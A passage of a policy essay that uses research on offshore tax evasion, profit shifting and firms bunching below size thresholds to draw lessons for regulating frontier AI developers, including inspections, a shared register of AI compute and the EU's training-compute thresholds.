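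The largest uncertainty is how much wealth Scandinavians held offshore. The estimated share of taxes evaded by the top 0.01 percent ranges from 12 percent, if they held no offshore wealth outside Switzerland, to 40 percent, if Scandinavians held as much offshore as the world average. The American and Scandinavian estimates are also not fully independent, because Gabriel Zucman co-wrote both studies and both use his estimate of global offshore wealth. But even the low Scandinavian figure is more than twice what the Danish auditors found.

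Alstadsæter and colleagues look to the banks that sold secrecy to explain why evasion rises so steeply among the rich. Each extra client brings in fees but raises the risk of a leak, so a bank does best with a few very rich clients. Many private banks accept only people with at least $10 million or $20 million. The researchers doubt that the cost of concealment explains the pattern, because a shell company costs a few hundred dollars, which a household with $2 million can afford.

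### The dispute over the size of the gap

The economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter criticised the March 2021 version of the American study, arguing that its estimates for the top were biased upwards. According to *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter* (Reck, Risch and Zucman, 2021), the two critics did not dispute that random audits miss a lot of offshore and private-business evasion, but they did dispute how much.

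Auten and Splinter's main objection concerned a correction for differences between auditors. The most thorough IRS auditors find about three times as much unreported income as the average one. Official statistics therefore estimate what thorough auditors would have found for everyone, a method called detection-controlled estimation. The 2021 version multiplied each person's detected evasion by a standard factor, usually about three. Auten and Splinter pointed out that someone with a lot of detected evasion had probably already met a thorough auditor. Tripling that amount would exaggerate the person's evasion and income, and inflate the figures for the top.

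Reck and colleagues agreed that this error exists but argued that another one offsets it. Suppose 10 percent of auditors find all evasion and the rest find a fifth of it. Together they find 28 percent, so the standard method multiplies detected evasion by about 3.6. That is too high for people who had a thorough auditor, for whom the factor should be 1, and too low for everyone else, for whom it should be 5. The net effect on the top 1 percent could go either way. When they tried factors that shrink as detected evasion grows, the estimate for the top 1 percent fell if they adjusted total income, but stayed about the same or rose if they adjusted each type of income separately.

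Auten and Splinter also thought that private firms under-reported about 15 percent of their profit, rather than 20 percent. Reck and colleagues reanalysed the S corporation audits and got about 19 percent. Auten and Splinter wanted to use the random audits of individuals to work out which owners were responsible. Reck and colleagues rejected this because auditors had examined so few firms in those audits, and those few were unlikely to be typical. Their objection is strong, since the proposal would rely on the same audits that had missed the evasion.

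The estimates have since come down somewhat. In 2021, Guyton and colleagues estimated that the top 1 percent failed to report more than 20 percent of their true income, including the correction for auditors. The December 2025 version distributes the correction differently and gives a benchmark of 17 percent, with a range of 14 to 22 percent depending on assumptions about hidden evasion. According to that version, the correction itself could move the rate for the top 0.1 percent by about 10 percentage points. The dispute continues in research on inequality. In *Income Inequality in the United States*, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2024) argue that Auten and Splinter assign untaxed partnership income to the wrong people.

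Detection-controlled estimation assumes that the best auditors find everything, a limitation that matters well beyond tax. Comparing auditors reveals only what some of them find and others miss, and hardly any auditor conducting random audits found offshore accounts.

### Inspecting a frontier developer

Inspections of AI developers could have the same problem. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a developer is breaking a rule. If an inspection that catches nine violations in ten finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2 percent. The random auditors caught at most four of the 187 people who later reported a foreign account for the first time. A clean report from an inspection that weak would leave the chance at nearly 20 percent, so it would be almost no evidence of compliance.

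An inspector who reads a developer's published safety framework and runs standard tests on its released model is in much the same position as the random auditors. Those checks might be enough for a small company with one product, but at a large one, the violation could involve a model that only staff use, a training run at an affiliate or a test result that few people have seen.

To do better, an inspector would first need records that the developer doesn't control. One of the IRS's most effective tools against offshore evasion was the "John Doe summons", a court order that makes a bank hand over records about clients the IRS can't yet name. The equivalent for AI would be the power to get records from cloud providers and chip sellers, and to compare the compute a developer bought or rented with the training runs it declared. It matters who produces the records. An S corporation's statement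 of its owner's income isn't independent third-party reporting if the owner runs the firm. A report by an evaluator the developer chose and paid deserves similar caution.

The inspector would also need the right to follow the activity into affiliates, contractors and internal systems, which the random auditors seldom did with private firms. This work takes time and specialists. The IRS has a specialist programme for very wealthy taxpayers, but staff from its small-business division carried out the random audits. An AI regulator has only a handful of frontier developers to examine, so it could use specialists every time. To avoid recording a slow investigation as a clean result, as happened in Denmark, it should also keep each inspection's record open until its specialists have finished.

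Finally, the regulator would need to estimate what share of violations its inspectors detect. Whenever a whistleblower or a leak exposes a violation, it could check whether inspectors had already examined that developer and missed it, as Guyton and colleagues did with the foreign accounts. With so few developers, such cases would be too rare to give a reliable rate. To get more data, the regulator could have a developer plant known violations in its records without telling the inspectors, and then count how many they find.

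## Offshore wealth before and after automatic information exchange

The American and Danish auditors missed offshore accounts largely because foreign banks didn't have to tell them anything. From 2009, governments tried to fix this. They signed treaties that let them ask for bank records, the United States threatened to tax foreign banks that didn't report, and then over a hundred countries agreed to send each other account data every year. Each reform reached some countries and people later than others or not at all, so economists could compare those it covered with those it didn't.

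### How an undeclared account works

Owning a foreign account is not illegal. The offence is leaving its income off a tax return, and the usual structure exists to stop the tax authority noticing. A French business owner might go about it like this:

1. She hires an intermediary, such as a wealth manager, a law firm or a company that sells corporate paperwork. Some of these sellers don't check who their customer is, as undercover experiments have found.
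2. The intermediary forms a company in Panama or the British Virgin Islands, which takes a few minutes. It is a shell company, with no staff and no business.
3. A nominee, someone who lends their name for a fee, signs as director or shareholder, so her name doesn't appear in the company's public papers.
4. The shell company opens an account in a secrecy jurisdiction, a place whose law forbids banks to reveal their customers. Switzerland was long the most important.
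5. The bank invests the money, and she doesn't declare the interest and dividends in France.

Money sent offshore may come back. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes "round-tripping", in which Americans send money to a tax haven and use a foreign investment company there to buy American shares and bonds.

Shell companies were common. *The End of Bank Secrecy* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) reports that almost 25 percent of bank deposits in tax havens belonged, on paper, to residents of other tax havens. But the bank knows the real owner, as HSBC's files showed, so the record that would expose the business owner already exists in Switzerland, and the reforms were meant to get it to France.

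### Information on request

In April 2009 the G20 governments threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties on exchanging bank information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year, and the G20 announced that the era of bank secrecy was over.

The treaties were weak because they worked only on request. France could ask Switzerland about a particular taxpayer if it already had a well-documented suspicion, but it couldn't ask for a list of French customers. From 2006 to 2010, the United States made 894 requests under more than 80 treaties. In 2008, a single Swiss bank admitted that it had over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

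Johannesen and Zucman measured the effect with confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements on how much the residents of each country hold in the banks of each haven. They had quarterly figures for 13 havens from late 2003 to mid-2011. They compared country-haven pairs that signed a treaty, such as France and Switzerland, with pairs that didn't.

A treaty reduced deposits by about 11 percent. Companies own perhaps half of the deposits and had no reason to react, so the drop among tax evaders may have been closer to 22 percent. Deposits that banks hold with each other, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, didn't change after a treaty, so the financial crisis or a general decline in the treaty-signing havens probably doesn't explain the drop.

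The money mostly went to other havens. Each extra treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2 percent in every haven it had no treaty with. Guernsey signed 19 effective treaties and lost 15 percent of its deposits, while Cyprus signed two and gained 60 percent. The total held in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion. In one case that became public, the wealth manager of one of France's richest people was taped suggesting that $160 million in undeclared Swiss accounts be moved to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France.

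A haven therefore gained customers by signing as few treaties as it could. Many havens also met their quota easily, since almost a third of the treaties havens signed in 2009 were with each other. Johannesen and Zucman concluded that a single agreement joined by all havens at once would work better than thousands of separate treaties.

The data cover only bank deposits, which made up about a quarter of foreigners' wealth in Switzerland. They also don't show whether evaders who left their money in place began declaring it, although separate Swiss figures showed no rise in declared income after the treaties.

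### Penalties for foreign banks

The United States had meanwhile pursued the banks directly. After an employee of the Swiss bank UBS revealed that the bank was helping Americans evade tax, UBS paid a $780 million fine in 2009 and handed over 4,450 of the 52,000 client names the government had demanded.

Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues (2019), in *Taxing Hidden Wealth*, used tax records to study how other account holders reacted. Americans must file a separate form if they hold more than $10,000 abroad. About 40,000 people a year had been filing it for the first time, and in 2009 about 90,000 did. The increase was steepest for large accounts and for havens. First-time filings for the Cayman Islands, for example, rose from about 300 to 4,500. Only about 15,000 of the new filers had joined the official amnesty. The others' reported investment income also jumped compared with that of people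 who had filed every year, which suggests that many of them hoped to become compliant without admitting that they had broken the rules before.

Johannesen and colleagues estimate that the crackdown led Americans to disclose about $100 billion in offshore wealth. That is a lot for a few court cases and an amnesty, but it was about a tenth of the roughly $1 trillion Americans held offshore at the time.

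In 2010 Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which replaced case-by-case pressure with a general rule. Every foreign financial institution must report its American customers to the US tax authority each year, or lose 30 percent of certain payments it receives from the United States. Reporting began in 2015. Few large banks can do without American investments, so the penalty gives a bank in Singapore a reason to comply even if Singapore's government has no interest in American tax collection.

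FATCA applied to all Americans at once, so its effect is harder to isolate. *Transparency and Tax Evasion* (De Simone, Lester and Markle, 2019) compares investment from havens into the United States before and after the law to look for round-tripping, in which Americans invest at home through havens. Share investment from havens fell by an average of $7.8 billion to $15.3 billion. The decline suggests that some Americans stopped round-tripping, but it doesn't show that they started paying tax. Some seem to have moved their money into property and art, which FATCA doesn't cover.

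### Automatic exchange

The Common Reporting Standard (CRS), which the OECD designed in 2014, extended the idea to other countries. Banks find out where each foreign customer is resident for tax purposes. Once a year they send their own government the customer's balance, interest, dividends and proceeds from sales, and that government forwards the data to the customer's home country. If the customer is a shell company, the bank is supposed to report the people who control it. Exchanges began in 2017, and 125 tax administrations were taking part by 2025.

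Studies found that bank deposits responded more to automatic exchange than to the earlier treaties, although estimates vary. *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) compared deposits in havens and other countries from 2014 to 2017 and found that the CRS cut haven deposits by 11.5 percent. *Exchange of Information and Bank Deposits in International Financial Centres* (O'Reilly, Parra Ramirez and Stemmer) used data up to 2019 and associated automatic exchange with a 22 percent fall in deposits, compared with about 10 percent for exchange on request.

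Falling deposits could again mean that people had found better hiding places. To settle that, researchers needed the tax records of the account holders, and Denmark provided them. Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2024), in *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange*, matched all 300,000 reports that Denmark had received from foreign banks to the tax returns and bank transfers of about 5 million adults. They found three effects:

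- **Bringing money home.** Transfers from people's own haven accounts rose from 2013, when the G20 endorsed automatic exchange, relative to other payments from havens. The wealth on their tax returns rose by the same amount, so they probably hadn't declared it before. This was the largest effect.
- **Declaring it.** The number of people who reported foreign financial income roughly tripled around 2016 and 2017. Countries joined the system in different years, and for each group of account holders the jump came in the year that their bank's country started reporting. Most had little foreign income, so this raised only modest revenue.
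- **Better audits.** The tax authority audited 500 people, chosen at random from those whose foreign banks had reported at least 5,000 kroner more income than they had, to estimate how much evasion it could now detect.

Together these closed about two-thirds of Denmark's offshore tax gap, the difference between the tax people owed on offshore wealth and the tax they paid. Boas and colleagues put the figure at about 70 percent in another summary of the research, *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*.

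The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimates that offshore tax evasion worldwide has fallen by about two-thirds in ten years. The observatory believes that more than 90 percent of offshore wealth used to go undeclared, which would mean that a bit over a quarter still does. But the worldwide estimate relies on the Danish result, and Denmark has an unusually capable tax authority. Boas and colleagues warn that developing countries may gain less because they have fewer staff to process the reports.

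Switzerland's experience also suggests that the richest evaders responded less. *The Compliance Effects of the Automatic Exchange of Information* (Baselgia, 2023), a study of the country's tax amnesty, estimates that automatic exchange led about 107,000 people to disclose 35.2 billion francs, more than 5 percent of GDP. The people who came forward after 2017 were much less wealthy than those who did so before, and Baselgia doubts that automatic exchange had much effect on the very richest, though some of them may have confessed earlier. A weaker response among the richest matters because hidden accounts belonged mostly to them, as Guyton and colleagues and the Scandinavian leaks showed.

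### What the reports still miss

Newer research compares the wealth banks report with independent estimates of offshore wealth. Boas, Collin and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS*, collected data from 16 countries, five of which had figures detailed enough for this comparison. Reports covered about 70 percent of estimated offshore wealth, or 54 percent after correcting for joint accounts, which banks report once for each owner. A later version with 26 countries, *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy*, gives a range of 38 to 93 percent for the countries with the best data. An overview by the EU Tax Observatory's Parrinello (2026), *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency*, puts the shortfall in havens at about 40 percent. Not all of the missing wealth is untaxed, since owners may declare it themselves and the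 CRS doesn't include accounts reported under FATCA.

Shell companies account for much of the difficulty in tracing accounts to their owners. In the 16 countries, companies and other entities held only 3 percent of the reported accounts but 48 percent of the money. Tax authorities could match 82 to 96 percent of all reports to a taxpayer, but for shell companies, Denmark and Britain had information on the real owner in only about 60 percent of cases.

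A leak from a bank in the Isle of Man shows how the owners of offshore wealth can go unreported. Bomare and Collin (2025), in *When Bankers Become Informants*, studied about 4,500 of the bank's customers. For 81 percent of the wealth that belonged to residents of participating countries, the rules made someone other than the bank responsible for reporting, usually an investment adviser, a trust company or a firm that manages shell companies. Some of these firms belong to the clients they are supposed to report on. The bank seems to have reported half of the wealth it did have to review. Another 32 percent of that wealth fell into gaps in the rules, and the researchers couldn't explain the remaining 18 percent, which may reflect information that only the bank had. The bank's own reports therefore covered about a tenth of the total. Outsiders don't know how much of the rest the other firms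 reported.

One gap is that banks don't have to report who owns "active" companies, those that earn most of their income from real business. The customer makes the initial declaration of whether a company is active. Another gap is an exemption for companies' older accounts with balances below $250,000. By contrast, the bank reported close to 100 percent of the wealth that people held in their own names.

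Customers also acted before the reports began. Companies whose owners lived in participating countries were about 10 percent more likely than others to close their accounts after their country's agreement was announced. Some offshore money went into buildings, which the CRS doesn't cover. Parrinello cites research finding that $45 billion, about 9 percent of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, ended up in British property. By January 2026, 26 countries had promised to exchange property data, starting in 2028 at the earliest.

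Other customers bought citizenship in another country, which can cost as little as $100,000. If a customer shows the bank the new passport, the bank may report the account to the wrong government. Deposits in tax havens from countries that sell citizenship rose by about 50 percent after they began selling it.

The effect of the CRS depends heavily on how seriously havens enforce it. According to research that Parrinello summarises, the amount of money returning home from havens with strong enforcement rose by up to 73 percent. The CRS had no measurable effect in havens that had formally joined but enforced it weakly.

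### The United States as a haven

The United States, the world's largest financial centre, receives data on Americans under FATCA but doesn't take part in the CRS. Casi and colleagues found that it had become attractive for foreigners' deposits. In *Automatic for the (tax) people*, Bénétrix, Emter and Schmitz (2023) likewise found that households moved deposits to havens outside automatic exchange.

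Congress tried to make American shell companies less useful for hiding money. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to name their beneficial owners to a bureau of the Treasury, which expected about 32 million to file. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, and they could leave out any American owners.

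This makes it easier for a foreigner to hide money behind, say, a Delaware company with an American bank account. The bank must still ask who owns the company, but it doesn't routinely send the answer to the owner's home country. A foreign tax authority that wants this information must already know whom to ask about, as France did in 2009. Parrinello notes that 57 countries had a central register of beneficial owners by 2024, although many European countries have since restricted public access to theirs.

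### A shared register of AI compute

Several countries could agree to keep a register of who owns and who rents large numbers of AI chips, so that each could check what developers declare about their training runs. Experience with the automatic exchange of bank account information suggests how to design it.

Chip sellers and cloud providers would have to report every large customer at fixed intervals, including those no one suspected. If members could only ask about named companies, they would miss a developer that trained a model through a subsidiary they had never heard of. The reports would also have to cover customers who had already left, or a developer could finish a three-month training run and close its account before the reporting date.

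Members would need a way to recognise the same company and the same chip in different reports. Tax authorities struggle to match companies partly because they have no company identification number that works in every country. Double counting is also a problem, and correcting for it cut Denmark's total for individuals' accounts in financial centres by 41 percent. A chip's owner, the data centre that houses it and the cloud company that rents it out might all report the same chip, so the register would need each chip's serial number.

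Membership would matter most for rented compute, because customers can easily switch to a data centre in another country. If countries joined one by one, those that stayed out would gain business, as Cyprus did, so it would be better for the main hosts of AI data centres to start together. The United States hosts more of this capacity than any other country, so a register without it would have a worse gap than the CRS has. Poorer countries with large data centres might need help with the paperwork. Under the CRS, countries generally receive data only if they can also send it, which has kept some developing countries out.

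For compute, the nearest equivalent to FATCA's penalty would be to stop selling advanced chips to any data-centre operator that failed to report or reported falsely. That would seriously threaten a company that wants to keep expanding, but not a small reseller that plans to close after one big deal. The duty to report should therefore fall on the manufacturer and the large operator, and they shouldn't be able to pass it to a reseller the way the Isle of Man bank could pass its duty to its clients' own firms. Members would also have to audit operators in each other's countries, because a government that hosts a profitable data centre may not inspect it closely.

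Finally, the register would need a look-through rule requiring operators to report each customer's ultimate parent and whoever actually uses the chips, with no exemption for customers that describe themselves as ordinary businesses. American chip controls already apply a test based on where a buyer's parent company has its headquarters. The register would also need to add together the chips a developer rents through different companies. Otherwise, if reporting began at 1,000 chips, a developer could avoid it by renting 900 through each of ten companies. The threshold should measure computing power rather than list particular products, or buyers would switch to unlisted chips, much as investors switched to London property. Operators would have to collect the ownership information themselves, because the government may have no record of who owns a company formed in Delaware.

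## How firms respond to borders and size thresholds

A multinational company can declare all its foreign subsidiaries and still pay less tax, because it has a lot of say over which subsidiary earns the profit. It doesn't depend on secrecy, as the owner of a hidden Swiss account does. Smaller firms can stay just below the size at which a rule begins to apply. AI developers could try to use borders or size thresholds in similar ways.

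### Moving profit without moving staff

Suppose a software group makes €1 billion a year in profit in a country with a 30 percent profit tax. It transfers its code and trademarks to a subsidiary in a tax haven with a 5 percent rate, and the home company pays that subsidiary €800 million a year in royalties. The royalties are deductible, so taxable profit at home falls to €200 million. The group's total tax drops from €300 million to €100 million without any programmers having to move.

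*The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) describes two other ways to shift profits. A subsidiary in a high-tax country can sell goods cheaply to a sister company in a tax haven, or buy from it at a high price. It can also borrow from the sister company and deduct the interest.

Most countries require a group to price its internal deals as if the two sides were unrelated. That works for goods with a market price, such as wheat, but nobody else sells the rights to this group's code, so the tax authority has little to compare the €800 million with. It is hard to tell from outside whether a group is avoiding tax by picking the most favourable price it can defend or evading tax by reporting a price it knows to be false.

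Profit shifting is hard to measure because company accounts rarely show what each subsidiary earns. According to Tørsløv and colleagues, the database that most earlier studies used contained only 17 percent of multinationals' global profits at the subsidiary level. Apple made €55.3 billion in profit in 2016, but the profits listed for its subsidiaries in the database added up to €2 billion.

Tax havens, like other countries, publish national statistics on foreign-owned firms. In these statistics, local firms in havens make 30 to 40 cents of pre-tax profit for every dollar they pay in wages. Foreign-owned firms there make far more, including $8 in Ireland. In high-tax countries, foreign-owned firms are slightly less profitable than local ones.

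The estimate assumes that without profit shifting, foreign firms in each haven would earn the same profit per dollar of wages as local firms. If foreign firms paid $10 billion in wages and booked $80 billion in profit, while local firms earned 35 cents per dollar of wages, then $3.5 billion would count as normal profit and $76.5 billion as shifted. Tørsløv and colleagues added up the results for 41 havens and concluded that multinationals shifted 36 percent of the profits they made outside their home countries in 2015, or about $616 billion. American groups shifted more than half of theirs, and other groups about a quarter.

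Tørsløv and colleagues calculate that machinery and other capital explain at most 10 percent of foreign firms' extra profitability, and their highest estimate of the share of profits shifted is 43 percent. American data are also evidence against other legitimate explanations, such as less competition. In the 1960s and 1970s, American companies' subsidiaries were about as profitable in havens as elsewhere. By 2015, they made $3.46 in profit per dollar of wages in havens and 46 cents elsewhere, although havens had only 8 percent of the subsidiaries' research staff.

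The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, argued that an earlier version of the study wrongly treated ordinary tax competition between developed countries as evasion. It compared this to treating New Yorkers who move to Florida like people who hide income in the Cayman Islands. Much profit shifting is indeed lawful, so it belongs under avoidance. But people who move to Florida have to live there, whereas these companies mostly moved profits and left their researchers where they were.

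An AI developer could transfer a model's weights to a foreign subsidiary as easily as a software company transfers its code. The transfer would help the developer avoid legal duties only if those duties depended on where the owner of the weights was based, and under the AI Act they don't.

### Banks and lighter rules

Banks face rules on their activities as well as taxes, so they are a closer comparison to AI developers. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, Houston, Lin and Ma (2012) tested whether banks move money to countries that regulate them lightly. They measured how fast banks from 26 countries increased their lending to and investment in 120 others from 1996 to 2007, and compared this with surveys of each country's banking rules.

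Banks moved money towards countries with lighter rules. Inflows to the countries with the fewest restrictions on what banks could do grew about 2.25 percentage points a year faster than inflows to those with the most, when average growth was only 2.9 percent. Banks also preferred countries with weaker supervisors and looser disclosure rules. In separate data on 301 large banks, those from countries with strict rules were more likely to open branches or subsidiaries where rules were lenient.

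Lenient rules had a much stronger effect where the receiving country was rich and protected property and creditors well. A typical difference in creditors' rights (one standard deviation) went with 6 percentage points more growth, well above the effect of going from the strictest to the most lenient rules on bank activities.

Houston and colleagues can't fully rule out that governments changed their rules in response to the money, but their results held when they compared each country with itself over time and controlled for its growth prospects. Karolyi and Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, found a similar pattern in 916 foreign takeovers, where buyers tended to come from countries with stricter rules than their targets' countries. Karolyi later wrote that not all such arbitrage is a cause for concern.

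The banking results count against the bleakest forecasts for AI. In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) expects AI companies to spread their operations across lax jurisdictions, as shipowners do when they register ships in Panama or Liberia. He argues that if owners of huge, easily tracked ships can do this, owners of software will find it easier. But registering a ship in Panama only changes its paperwork, whereas a large training run needs reliable electricity, thousands of chips and courts that will protect the investment. Developers who want lighter rules seem more likely to choose a rich, stable country than a remote island. Nussbaum's forecast fits smaller models better, since a small company can run them almost anywhere.

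### A minimum tax with several collectors

In 2021 more than 135 countries agreed on a tax that makes profit shifting less rewarding. The global minimum tax covers groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million and aims for an effective rate of at least 15 percent in every country where they operate. If a group pays less than that in a haven, someone can charge a "top-up" tax for the difference. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, explains who:

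1. The haven itself can charge the top-up.
2. If it doesn't, the country of the group's parent company can.
3. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

The software group above paid 5 percent on its €800 million in the haven, so it would owe another 10 percent, or €80 million (ignoring an allowance for local staff and buildings). Shifting profits would still save it €120 million a year, down from €200 million.

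The order in which governments can collect the tax matters more than the rate. When havens signed information-sharing treaties in 2009, Cyprus gained deposits by signing only two. A haven that refuses to charge the top-up tax gains much less. The group still owes the money and another government collects it, so the haven would do better to collect the €80 million itself.

Ireland, one of the 41 havens in the profit-shifting estimate, now does so. The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026) reports record corporate tax receipts for November and attributes them partly to strong earnings in the technology sector. The Irish government expects the top-up to bring in €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). These receipts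 don't show that profits have returned to the countries where companies earned them, because groups may still book their profits in Ireland and pay more tax there.

The United States then obtained an exemption from part of the system. According to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*, President Trump withdrew from the agreement in January 2025, objecting that it gave other countries power over American income, and threatened retaliation against countries that charged top-ups. The G7 governments agreed in June 2025 to accommodate him. On 5 January 2026, the 147 countries and territories in the negotiations adopted the exemption as part of a "side-by-side" system.

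From 2026, a group with an American parent can choose to owe nothing under the second and third steps, on the grounds that American law already taxes its worldwide profits adequately. It still owes any top-up that the haven itself charges, and the full rules still apply to it for 2024 and 2025. A haven can't exempt American groups from its top-up, because the tax would then no longer qualify under the agreement. The United States is the only country with this status so far, and could lose it if Congress substantially cut the regular corporate tax rate or abolished the American minimum tax.

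So an American group still pays at least 15 percent in Ireland. If it books its profits in a haven with no top-up tax, other governments can no longer make up the difference, and only American law sets a minimum. This matters because American groups shifted a far larger share of their profits than others did. Mayer Brown raises the possibility that foreign groups might move their parent companies to the United States to get the same treatment. American business groups welcomed the deal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Business Cheers OECD Deal on ‘Side-by-Side’ Global Tax System* (2026). The campaigner Zorka Milin told the International Bar Association that the deal "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the tax. The OECD, which hosted the negotiations, promises an evidence-based review of whether the system stays fair to all its members.

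American groups still pay the part of the tax that each country charges on profits booked within its own borders, but other governments gave up the power to collect on those groups' profits elsewhere. AI rules may be vulnerable in the same way. The leading developers outside China are mostly American, so a European duty that applies to models sold in Europe should be easier to defend in Washington than one that covers an American company's conduct worldwide. A future American AI law could also become the basis for a similar exemption, even if it were less strict than the European one.

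### Staying just below the line

A size threshold gives firms a reason to stay below it, or to appear to. Normally the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases. If a rule begins at 50 employees and firms avoid it, more firms than expected will have 49 employees and fewer will have 50 or slightly more. To measure this bunching, economists fit a smooth curve to the numbers of firms at sizes well away from the threshold, then compare the curve with the actual number of firms near it.

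In Spain, a special unit of the tax authority monitors firms with more than €6 million in annual revenue. Miguel Almunia and David Lopez-Rodriguez showed in *Under the Radar* (2018) that firms bunched just below that amount. Their evidence suggests that firms mostly understated their sales rather than selling less. Bunching was stronger in industries where sales leave a better paper trail, probably because the unit monitors firms more effectively when it has invoices to check.

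Many French labour laws, including the duty to set up a works council, take effect when a firm reaches 50 employees, and the number of firms drops sharply at that size. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen estimated that these rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. Their model assumes that firms stay below the threshold by hiring fewer people than they otherwise would. But in 2010 Nila Ceci-Renaud and Paul-Antoine Chevalier had found much weaker bunching just below 50 in payroll records than in firms' tax filings, so some firms probably had more staff than they declared.

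What a government can do depends on whether a firm actually stays below the threshold or only reports that it does. A firm that really stops at 49 employees has broken no rule, so inspecting it would achieve nothing, even though the economy loses the jobs and output the firm would have added. A firm that employs 55 and declares 49 is evading the rule, and an inspector with its payroll could prove it. A firm might also split itself into two companies of 30, which is lawful unless the rule adds them together.

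A developer near a compute threshold has the same three options: train its model less, understate the training it did, or divide the work between companies. Training less sacrifices little capability if the model would only just have crossed the threshold. A run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, would need only a 10 percent cut to fall below the European threshold. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have to cut its training compute by 98 percent, and would lose any chance of a leading model. Any bunching just below the threshold should therefore occur among second-tier models, and the most capable models should stay far above it.

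The Spanish result also implies that the more effectively the AI Office examines models above 10^25 FLOP, the more reason developers will have to stay below that threshold. The office therefore needs some way to examine the more lightly regulated models below it.

### How the EU counts training compute

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Published estimates usually include only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge and varied dataset. The AI Act instead uses a cumulative total that includes the compute for everything a developer does to improve the model before release, such as generating artificial training data and fine-tuning the model on specific tasks.

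The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide for two ways of estimating the total. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran and the speed they achieved. The architecture method works from the model's design. For a standard language model, a common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

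where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. With two methods, a regulator can check one against the other. An estimate based on the model's design that came out far below what the cloud provider's records implied would need explaining.

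The guidelines also decide when a modified model counts as new. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that a model remains the same model when the original developer, or someone acting on its behalf, trains it further, even after release. The developer therefore can't restart the compute count by calling the next stage a new product. An unrelated company that modifies the model becomes responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and then only for the modification. For companies that can't know or estimate the original compute, the guidelines give fallback figures (Slaughter and May, 2025).

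Setting the threshold as a fraction of the original model's training compute is a sensible way to spare the thousands of companies that make small adjustments to someone else's model. But the larger the original model's training compute, the more compute a modifier can use without becoming a provider. If the original is large enough, a third of its training compute could exceed 10^25 FLOP, the amount that brings a model trained from scratch under the strictest rules.

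The European rules add things up differently from the minimum tax:

| | Global minimum tax | EU compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What is added together | Revenue of every company in the group | Compute used on one model, across all stages of training |
| What links two companies | Inclusion in the same consolidated accounts | One does the work on the other's behalf |
| Position just below the line | Outside the tax | The Commission can still designate the model |

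The tax test is easier to apply because accountants already decide which companies belong in a group's accounts, and auditors check those decisions. To show that one company trained a model on another's behalf, a regulator may need contracts and emails. Proving this could be difficult if the two companies share an owner but each says it acted independently. A test based on ownership alone would be simpler, and the New York law already uses common control to add up revenue. A separate problem is how to add up chips across several data centres.

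The EU threshold also applies to each model separately, so a developer could train many models just below it without triggering the systemic-risk duties for any of them. This makes sense if the danger comes from what a single model can do, but less so if a developer combines several models into one product. In that case, the tax approach of adding up everything the group does would catch more.

The EU rules are in one respect harder to escape than a tax threshold, because a developer can't be sure of avoiding them by staying below the compute threshold. A Spanish firm with true sales of €5.9 million knows that it is outside the large-firm unit. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, even if it was trained with only 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A provider above the threshold can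 argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and it escapes the extra duties if the Commission agrees. A wealthy developer also has room to argue about how compute is counted, because the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes (2025)* raises the problem that some techniques get more capability out of less training compute. No rule for counting compute can solve this. The Commission can designate a model or change the threshold, but both take time, and someone has to notice the model first.

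### Do AI models bunch?

No published study appears to have tested whether models bunch below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Such a test would have very little data, since only around 20 models appeared to be above 10^25 in early 2025, whereas tax researchers have data on many thousands of firms. Suppose the smooth curve predicted five models in a narrow band just below the line, and there were actually eight. Chance alone would produce eight or more about 13 percent of the time, so the result would not be strong evidence of bunching.

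The data are also poor because developers often don't disclose training compute, so outsiders estimate it. If an estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true figure might be anywhere from 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25. Errors that large would hide a cluster of models just below the threshold.

Even a clear cluster of models just below a compute threshold might have causes other than avoidance. *Data-Centric AI Governance (2024)* observes that researchers have their own reasons to reduce the compute that training requires. It also reports that the largest models of the time all fell short of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. That wasn't evidence of avoidance, because GPT-4, for example, finished training in 2022, before any such threshold existed.

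A better test would look for a change over time. If developers are reacting to the law, models should cluster just below 10^25 only after the EU adopted that threshold, and they should not cluster similarly below an arbitrary figure such as 3 × 10^25. The clustering should also be weaker among models not offered in Europe. This test still wouldn't distinguish developers who train with less compute from those who underreport it. To do that, a researcher would have to compare declared compute with cloud providers' records.

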